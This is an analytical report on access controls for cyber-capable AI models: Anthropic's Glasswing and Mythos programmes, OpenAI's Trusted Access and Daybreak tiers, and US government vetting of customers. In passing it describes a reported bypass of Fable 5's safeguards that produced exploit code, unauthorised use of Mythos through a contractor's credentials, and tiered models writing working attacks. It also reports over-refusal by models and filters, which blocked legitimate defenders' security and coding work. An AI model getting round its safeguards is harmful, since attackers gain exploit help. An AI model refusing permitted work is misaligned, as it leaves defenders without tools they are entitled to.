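Security vendors had a particular reason to worry. Shares in seven of them fell 5% to 11% after Fortune reported in March that the model existed. Two of the seven, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were on Glasswing's launch list. The other five, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable, were not, though some of them may have been among the other 40. In June, Axios considered it an open question whether companies with access would build products that others could not match. Vendors that wanted to build on Mythos 5 could later register their interest through Anthropic's *Build on Claude Mythos 5* form. Anthropic promises there to follow up if the product "looks like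 a fit", but gives no criteria.

JPMorganChase was the only bank on the launch list. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody broke into a customer's email account. Banks that Anthropic had not picked, wherever they were based, could not use the model this way. They missed an opportunity, but this is not evidence that they lost money because they were excluded.

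The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but the US order ten days later showed that foreign users could lose a model overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such restrictions push other countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, including Chinese models. Hurel points to Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Countries also have cost and language reasons to choose open models, so access to Mythos was probably a minor factor in decisions already under way.

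The October rules still allow location to count against an applicant. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that somebody will divert the model's capabilities or that a government will force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest company can fail on any of these points because of where it is or whom it serves.

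### A leak through a contractor

On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that people outside the approved organisations were using Mythos Preview. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) account of the report, a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement. One member worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group used that person's credentials. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

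According to Fortune (2026), the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems and that it had no sign the activity had spread further. It did not confirm the rest of the account at the time.

If the report is right, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and none of the organisations Anthropic had chosen was at fault. Even perfect judgement about applicants would therefore not have helped. The group had used the model regularly for two weeks, which suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had either missed this use or not yet led to action.

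The same weakness exists inside every licensee. If 50 organisations had 20 users each, 1,000 people could share their logins, as many as the imagined LLaMA researchers.

Anthropic's later rules deal with some of this. A licensee in the upper two tiers may add only people from the team named in its application. If it exceeds its seat limit in Anthropic's console, all of its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit. An organisation cannot lend its access to outside testers for Red Team work, because the testing firm should apply separately. The rules do not cover Anthropic's own contractors, who need the same checks even though they never apply for a licence.

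### The arguments over a short invited list

The best argument for inviting a few organisations is speed. Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public knew about the scheme, and they were scanning code on a large scale within weeks of the launch. Taking applications first would have used up part of the head start. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security expert Alex Stamos warned of a time when every ransomware gang could find and exploit bugs at minimal cost. Anthony Grieco of Cisco, one of the partners, also stressed that protecting critical infrastructure was urgent.

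A short list also makes oversight easier. Anthropic could talk to each partner, learn which uses were legitimate and pass on techniques that worked. That would be difficult with 10,000 licensees. But the contractor leak showed that close contact with partners does not guarantee control over everyone who can access the model.

Starting with widely used software also made sense, and it largely explains why large firms were favored. Microsoft was on the list because a great many people run its software. But the choice also gave large companies an advantage over smaller competitors, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in pleasing major customers. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell how much each consideration mattered. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had a competing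 product to promote, and it too limited its most permissive model to vetted users at first, though it planned to verify thousands of individuals.

Hurel accepts that developers may need tiers of access. Her objection is about accountability: who sets the tiers, which published criteria they use, and what an excluded organisation can do. Anthropic had suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of security work, but it did not propose that the body should decide who got the model or hear complaints from those left out.

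Access by invitation also makes wrongful refusals harder to detect than an application process does, because an organisation that the developer never invited leaves no application to review.

The October programme improved on this by publishing its tiers, much of the evidence applicants should provide and general reasons for refusal. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The rules describe no appeal to anyone other than Anthropic.

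Early partners also kept an advantage, because Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, without requiring reapproval for the models they already used. New applicants have to justify their need for that tier, and Anthropic tells most infrastructure organisations doing defensive work that they do not need it. Some of the original partners might therefore not qualify if they had to apply now.

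Anthropic had good reason to move quickly in April, but publishing criteria would not have slowed it down much. It could have sent the same 50 invitations on the same day and published a page explaining how it chose the recipients and how others could request access.

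## Trusted Access for Cyber: access by verified identity and tier

OpenAI opened its scheme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. Individuals could apply for the basic level without an invitation by proving their identity online. OpenAI has since split the scheme into tiers and renamed it Daybreak Access. It still reserves the least restricted versions of its strongest models for approved organisations.

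### From a pilot to thousands of defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, initially as a way around a filter. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model the company's first to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI rates dangerous abilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate a cyberattack, but it added automated monitors as a precaution.

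These monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, an older model with weaker hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, they could also flag legitimate security work or unrelated work. Affected users could get the newer model back by verifying their identity, and a company could ask its OpenAI representative to cover a whole team. OpenAI hoped very few people would need to join Trusted Access, because it planned to judge most requests one at a time instead of restricting whole accounts. Researchers who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invite-only programme.

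On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI set a much larger target of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a finished program without its source code. Members had to provide further proof that they were defenders before they could request the model. Willison (2026) called OpenAI's announcement "difficult to follow".

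Two days later, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), OpenAI named 17 organisations that had signed up, seven of them large American banks. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also on Glasswing's launch list, so the two companies' best-known early licensees overlapped even though OpenAI took applications and Anthropic sent invitations. OpenAI chose which members to publicise, so the list doesn't show how many freelancers and small firms also got in.

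### The three GPT-5.5 tiers

In May, OpenAI offered a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to organisations that defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access available at the time.

| Access | What the user needed | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | An ordinary account | General work, including programming |
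| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | OpenAI's approval after vetting | Reviewing code, sorting reported flaws, analysing malware, checking that a patch works |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Separate approval, stronger verification and tighter account controls | Authorised penetration testing and controlled tests of whether an attack works |

From 1 June, individuals using the most capable and permissive models also had to turn on stricter sign-in security. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. The middle tier still blocked requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

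OpenAI illustrated the boundaries with two requests. The first was for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a toolkit that many websites use. A defender might need such an attack to check that a fix works. With standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 refused and offered alternatives, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, it wrote the attack and built a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

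The second request was to run the attack against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused and offered a safer check. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool and used it to break into a test server.

The second request named a target but included no proof that the user had permission to attack it. The model's answer depended on the account's tier, so OpenAI's earlier approval of the applicant had to substitute for evidence about that job.

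At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not much more capable. The full version in June was more capable too. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Applicants who didn't get into the top tier were now missing out on a model that was both more capable and less restricted.

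### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and Astra

OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider security initiative, in May, and on 10 August it reorganised access into two tiers under that name. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that OpenAI runs around its general models, although the models themselves can still refuse a request. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released the same day.

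OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

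Blue approval gave almost no benefit for this kind of work. However, OpenAI chose advanced requests, so the test provides little evidence about code review or incident response, which Blue is meant for. The test also measured only whether a model would help. A high completion rate is good only if screening has kept attackers out of Red, because the model would otherwise help them too.

The 57.3% figure shows that approval for the top tier didn't end refusals either. Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and OpenAI trained its successor partly in response. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on several companies' models, but gives no figure for how common this was.

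In the same week, OpenAI was holding back a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI began a limited release in September and reserved Astra's less restricted security features for Red organisations. By late November, Blue members could use Astra only with the same safeguards as everyone else, according to OpenAI's overview of the scheme. They could get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI was working to give Blue members fewer refusals on Astra too.

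The access an approval gives therefore changes whenever OpenAI releases a model. A Blue member who passed every check in August could find in November that the approval had no effect on the newest models. Red approval no longer gives the highest level of access, because GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires a separate approval.

OpenAI also narrowed who could apply. In August it described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red access as an exception. A penetration tester who works alone therefore can't apply for Red, the tier that covers penetration testing. In October, by contrast, Anthropic began letting individual researchers apply for Mythos 5.1.

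Organisations that don't want to apply can hire a company that already has access. Since June, approved security firms have been able to use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in their products and services. In August, OpenAI extended this to Blue and Red, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). The customer benefits from the model, but only the security firm can use it directly.

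Through its Patch the Planet project, OpenAI has offered maintainers of open-source software another route. It pays outside experts to use the models, check the results and bring maintainers finished patches. *Daybreak*, an undated OpenAI programme page, reports that maintainers had accepted 458 of 661 patches (69%). The project spares volunteers the screening and much of the repair work, but it covered only 65 projects. The same page announces $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for groups such as community banks, nonprofits and local governments. The subsidy helps with the price, but applicants still need OpenAI's approval, which buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee.

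### An individual's application

A freelance researcher who wants Daybreak Blue in late November 2026 must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the scheme.

She first secures her account by turning on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. She registers at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, a small device she uses to sign in. A passkey stored on her phone doesn't count as the physical key. OpenAI then signs her out of every device, and she signs back in with one of the new methods. If she loses all her sign-in methods and her recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently.

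She can start the identity check only after that. If she passes, she selects the physical key she will use for Daybreak and checks whether OpenAI has approved her.

An applicant may have to pay for a subscription and buy a key before finding out whether OpenAI will accept her. This is hardest on people with little money and unusual documents. Employees can face another obstacle, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on company-managed accounts.

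In August, OpenAI planned to require keys on all individual accounts from 1 September, but it later gave existing members until 1 October. The keys make a stolen password harder to use. Stolen or borrowed credentials are a risk, as the reported Mythos leak through a contractor showed.

The published checklist for individuals covers the plan, account security and identity. OpenAI may ask about an applicant's security work during its review, but the checklist does not require her to prove that she does any. For Blue, the scheme therefore seems to depend much more on knowing who the user is than on knowing her occupation.

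### A company's application

Suppose a hospital group wants Red access so that its security team can attack its own systems to find weak points. Someone on the team can start the application, but an administrator has to submit it, according to the August version of OpenAI's instructions. One application covers both the API and OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona, the outside company that checks identities, next emails the contact named on the form and verifies the business. OpenAI then runs its own checks and decides whether the hospital group qualifies for Blue, Red or both. It sends an administrator a welcome email when the account is ready.

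OpenAI leaves the new access switched off, so the security team can't use it yet. The hospital group must require staff to sign in through a single system that it controls. An administrator then gives Daybreak access to the approved people, or to an API project used only for internal work. These settings take effect after about 10 to 15 minutes. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, staff who sign in through ChatGPT must also turn Daybreak on before making a request. If the group has the extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its API requests must normally come from internet addresses on an approved list.

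OpenAI suggests testing the setup with the React flaw from its May comparison. A refusal could mean that someone has chosen the wrong project, key or model, or that a safeguard still applies to the request. A small team could easily mistake a wrong setting for a rejection.

The onboarding guide gives times for the settings but not for OpenAI's decision, which is probably the longest part of the process, so the hospital group can't tell whether to plan its tests for next week or next quarter.

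### Why OpenAI wants to see the requests

Some honest organisations can pass the identity check and still have trouble getting access because of how they want to use the model. In April 2026, OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that its permissive models might come with limits on uses it could not see, especially zero data retention and access through third-party platforms.

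Zero data retention makes misuse harder to detect because a single request rarely reveals much about intent. Suppose a company approved to test its own network starts sending requests that mention a dozen unrelated businesses. Each request could pass as routine testing, but together they would look alarming. If OpenAI keeps no record, its staff can't go back and read the requests in sequence, and they can't easily investigate when a victim complains.

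When a customer reaches the model through a third-party platform, such as a cloud company's, OpenAI may also know less about who is using it, where it is running and why. The cloud company might have some of that information, but OpenAI needs it to notice when a customer uses the model for an unapproved purpose.

OpenAI has since begun admitting some of these customers. It now offers Blue and Red through Amazon Bedrock, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval. Projects with zero data retention can use GPT-6 Cyber, though they generally have to set up Private Safety Processing. According to ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?*, this system looks for harmful patterns across related requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI was still testing it with early customers when ContentGrip described it.

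If it works, a security firm will be able to use a helpful model without disclosing its clients' secrets. But it might miss misuse that a human reader would recognise, and OpenAI would have no stored text to check if an alert were disputed.

### The case for automatic criteria

OpenAI justifies this design on grounds of practicality and fairness. It wants to use objective criteria, such as identity verification, and automate more of the process over time. In its April post, it argued that a company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that access should depend more on evidence than on manual decisions.

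The practical part is convincing, because no reasonable number of reviewers could get to know the hundreds of thousands of potential users that Anthropic expected. An automated identity check can also run at any hour and doesn't favour an applicant who has an executive's email address.

Access decisions can be fair only if the criteria are clear. OpenAI says it considers four factors: identity and trust, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It doesn't explain how it weighs them or what is enough to qualify. The last factor is hard to call objective, and it could easily favour a famous security company over an unknown volunteer. Anthropic's October rules are much more specific about evidence.

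OpenAI also relies least on automation where a mistake would do the most damage. It makes a separate decision about who gets Red, and another about who gets GPT-6 Cyber. This is sensible, but it means OpenAI still chooses which defenders get the best tools.

A more basic objection is that identity doesn't prove intent. When OpenAI launched the scheme, it acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" could come from someone planning a patch or someone planning an attack. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the operators posed as legitimate security testers.

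Verification is still useful because it attaches a name to an account, which should deter people with a career to lose, and makes it harder for a banned user to return the next day. OpenAI concedes on its application form for companies that these measures won't prevent all misuse and says it relies on them together with its other safeguards.

This makes a light identity check easier to justify for Blue than for Red. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.6 Sol still refused 98% of the advanced requests under Blue, so a dishonest member would have gotten little of the most dangerous help. GPT-5.6-Cyber refused only 5% under Red. For Red, OpenAI needs evidence that the applicant has permission to attack particular systems, which a passport doesn't provide.

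### Refusals, waiting times and appeals

OpenAI publishes how often its models refuse test requests, but it doesn't publish the number of applications for Trusted Access, the share it approves, or how many members it has removed for misuse. It also doesn't publish how long decisions take, though Axios reported that in April it expected onboarding to take time. Without these figures, nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how often it rejects legitimate applicants or admits attackers. An approval rate would show the share of applicants OpenAI turns away, but a low rate wouldn't prove that the screen was too strict, since many attackers might be applying.

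The available evidence on appeals comes from OpenAI's support pages and a few complaints. According to the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support staff told the rejected security researcher mentioned earlier that the scheme allowed neither retries nor appeals, but the website kept prompting the researcher to try again. A colleague on the same team gained access after several attempts on different devices. The researcher suspected that accidentally applying as an organisation had caused the problem.

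By late November, the website offered some applicants another attempt. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, support staff still couldn't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic invites rejected applicants to return with better evidence, but an OpenAI applicant who doesn't know why they were refused can't tell what evidence would help.

In the clearest documented failure, several Blue members lost their access without warning around 19 August. One had received it eight days earlier, and another had used it for more than a month. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, OpenAI blamed a technical issue that affected "a limited set of users" and told them to verify their identity again.

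Several members who tried this reported that the system rejected them, and some said they could no longer start the check after three failed attempts. Support staff told one member that they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. People who got back in easily had little reason to post, so the thread doesn't show how many members stayed locked out.

OpenAI later apologised in its troubleshooting guide, explaining that it had corrected an error in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. This wording suggests that the error may have let some people in without a proper check. If so, some of the August rejections may have corrected wrongful admissions. Others may have wrongly refused people who qualified. A reviewer who could read each file and change the result might have been able to distinguish the two, but OpenAI's support staff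 had no authority to do that.

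## GPT-5.6 and the US government's list of approved customers

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers whose names it had given to the US government. The public got the model 13 days later. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber themselves, but federal officials took part in choosing those of GPT-5.6 and published no criteria.

### The executive order of 2 June

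President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 earlier that month. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of AI models' hacking skills and to design a voluntary review with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

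The partners are supposed to help secure critical infrastructure, but the order does not specify who qualifies, how to apply or what a rejected company can do.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. Some press reports, including the Associated Press story *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* in the Los Angeles Times, instead describe a review of up to 30 days before public release. Ordinary customers could wait longer than that, because the partners' head start is added to the 30 days and the order doesn't limit its length.

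Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The clause does not ban either practice, so agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that invoked export controls. The letter barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, three days after Fable 5 went on general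 sale.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

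Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the security expert Alex Stamos reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond those other public models already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. The government didn't publish its own evidence, so outsiders could not weigh the two sides.

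On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 according to 9to5Mac. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Some accounts give 18 days, counting from the start of the controls on 12 June until they were lifted, while others give 19, counting until Fable 5 returned.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Some customers therefore still faced extra refusals after the suspension ended.

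### How customers got onto the GPT-5.6 list

Sam Altman posted on launch day that OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but was starting with a limited preview at the US government's request, according to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank.

The request came out of talks with two White House bodies, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. On 24 June, Altman told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. The Decoder article *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* takes this from a report in The Information, a technology news site. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, also called Altman and warned him not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies.

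OpenAI shared customer names with the government and received feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not name the first customers, but it expected the list to grow the following week. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got the models through Amazon Bedrock.

OpenAI put the names forward, so a company that wanted access presumably had to persuade OpenAI first. It is unclear what government officials looked for, and the public accounts don't mention anyone they turned down. Knowing how many names they rejected would help clarify whether the government was really screening customers or only delaying access for those OpenAI had chosen.

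Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, ran more tests on GPT-5.6. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July, and it began "expanding preview access globally" in the meantime, Engadget reported.

### Approval, and the White House's denial

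Axios' *Scoop* (8 July 2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for the wide release. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases. Any testing or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

OpenAI's public wording falls between the two accounts. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from informing the government as a courtesy to giving it a veto.

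The official had a point about the law, since OpenAI was under no order comparable to Anthropic's and could have launched anyway. But that would have been a large risk. Two weeks earlier, Lutnick's department had forced a rival's best models off the market with a single letter, and now Lutnick was calling OpenAI. The company may have felt unable to refuse his request even if it regarded it as voluntary.

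The denial is harder to accept as a description of what happened. The scope of a release includes which customers get access, and Altman had told his staff that the government would make that decision customer by customer. His account reached the public second-hand, but he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to employees who would have to carry out the arrangement.

On 17 July, CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would go further, requiring developers to get the US government's approval before bringing partners into any model launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this requirement covered the partner lists of both Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. The White House again replied that it does not approve releases (Quartz, 2026).

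Later events only partly support CNBC's report. After the export controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, and its October rules provide for joint review of applicants to its top tier. But Anthropic decides on the two lower tiers itself, and the steps OpenAI published for companies joining Daybreak start with an identity check and end with OpenAI's own decision, with no government stage. Officials seem to have kept a say over the most sensitive access without approving every licensee.

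### A framework that the public cannot read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August it went through the document with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. It did not plan to publish the framework.

Most public information comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review, during which the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

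Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) notes that these models did not yet match the best American closed ones. But the gap was narrowing. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to Quartz. As unscreened open models improve, screening the customers of closed models does less to stop attackers.

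Even so, the exemption makes practical sense, because a list of approved customers is useless for a model that its developer has already published.

Fortune (2026) reported that even much of the industry did not know who the trusted partners were. Outsiders also could not tell whether foreign governments might qualify. The European Union declined to comment on this and Britain did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

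In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership of the trusted partner programme might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. There were no published criteria, and companies that wanted to join didn't know how, or even whether to approach the developer, the NSA or the White House.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain, in unclassified form and within 30 days, how it would classify models, which agencies would decide and how a developer could appeal (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*). By early September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was also asking the administration to publish the rules (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

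In August, the American nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the two White House offices that had asked for the GPT-5.6 preview. It also sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that would apply before a full ruling. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that officials are choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress.

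Trusted partner status still had no published criteria on 9 October, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The administration's AI task force met six developers on 3 December about the separate White House accord, but the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern auditors and internal controls, not who gets early access.

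### The security case for government screening

A developer can check an applicant's documents, company registers and public sanctions lists. Document checks would not catch a security firm that has valid papers but is a front for a foreign military, which is among the most dangerous cases. An intelligence agency may know about such a firm. It might be unable to share the evidence with the AI company, but it could advise the company to leave the firm off the list.

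The government's interests also differ from OpenAI's. The company earns money from each customer it admits, while most of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on other people. Officials responsible for protecting hospitals and power grids have more reason to consider that harm. They may also know better which organisations most need the model. A developer might overlook rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but the June order directs agencies to help them get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

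The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It concludes that seeing a model early may help agencies detect ways it could be abused. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) criticizes the secrecy but accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle.

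But these two sources mainly support testing the model. To justify choosing the customers as well, officials would need to know something useful about them. That is plausible for an obscure foreign firm, but less so for a first group of 20 if they were mostly large companies that OpenAI already knew well. Government intelligence would add the most to a programme with thousands of applicants, such as Daybreak.

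Secret evidence also makes wrongful refusals harder to correct. Suppose an honest engineer is refused access because an intelligence agency confused her with someone of the same name in its files. If OpenAI had rejected her over a bad document scan, she could send a better one. But she can't correct a file she doesn't know exists, and OpenAI may not know about it either.

Officials have interests besides the public interest. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. This doesn't prove that the dispute influenced the June order against Fable 5, but published criteria would have made that suspicion easier to test.

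### The objections

OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has a financial interest in objecting, since it loses sales when it can't sell a model, but its point about defenders holds regardless of that interest.

Anthropic accepts more government power than the order provides. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that the process for the Fable 5 order met none of those standards.

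Others objected to the lack of rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. A formal licence would at least give applicants conditions to read and a decision to challenge, whereas a company left off an informal list may not even be able to show that it was rejected.

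De Mooy thinks the government could fix much of this without revealing its secret tests. Export rules for encryption long used a published measure, key length in bits, so companies could work out whether the rules applied to them while the government's methods stayed classified. She wants similar public thresholds for AI models, and published criteria for who gets access. Under her proposal, if a review ran out of time, the model would be released unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and could appeal restrictions on their models. Most of these protections are for developers, and would-be customers would benefit mainly from the access criteria.

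The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on what a trusted partner does. It also objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it.

In a June commentary for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel predicts that treating access as a national security matter will have three consequences, which she calls fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

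Under fragmentation, each developer and each government sets its own terms for access. Hurel contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU's AI Office published legal powers to demand information and evaluate models. Fragmentation also hurts outside testers, because nobody has agreed how much access they need. The GPT-5.6 preview fits Hurel's description, since OpenAI and the government improvised the arrangement for one model.

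Hurel uses "exclusion" to mean that everyone outside the United States may have to wait for access or go without. The US government first restored Mythos 5 to American organisations only, and OpenAI widened the GPT-5.6 preview globally only two days before the public launch. She cites a British plan for a "fully sovereign" model backed by defence companies as an example of the push for home-grown models.

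She worries most about capture. Without a shared standard, each developer has to bargain alone with the government, which can then shape what the developer sells. A company that officials have just labelled a security risk can hardly refuse a "voluntary" request. Developers also have a reason to go along, because giving the government early access can help them win contracts and keep rivals out.

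Events since June both support and complicate this fear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to Politico's reporting in Campus Technology. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model during development, without government interference, and the White House agreed. So the largest developers did not bargain entirely alone, and they and the government seem to have influenced each other. Smaller developers that weren't invited could not read the rules at all.

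### What the delay cost customers

The waits were short compared with the eight weeks for which Anthropic kept the Glasswing list closed.

| Model | Who waited | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | US organisations approved on 26 June | 12 to 26 June | 14 |
| Fable 5 | All customers | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | The general public | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

The best estimate of the delay the government caused for GPT-5.6 is 13 days, because Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch on 26 June. This may be slightly too high, because OpenAI might have found a problem in those two weeks and wanted the time anyway. Its announcement also cites its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release, and outside experts kept testing the safeguards during the preview.

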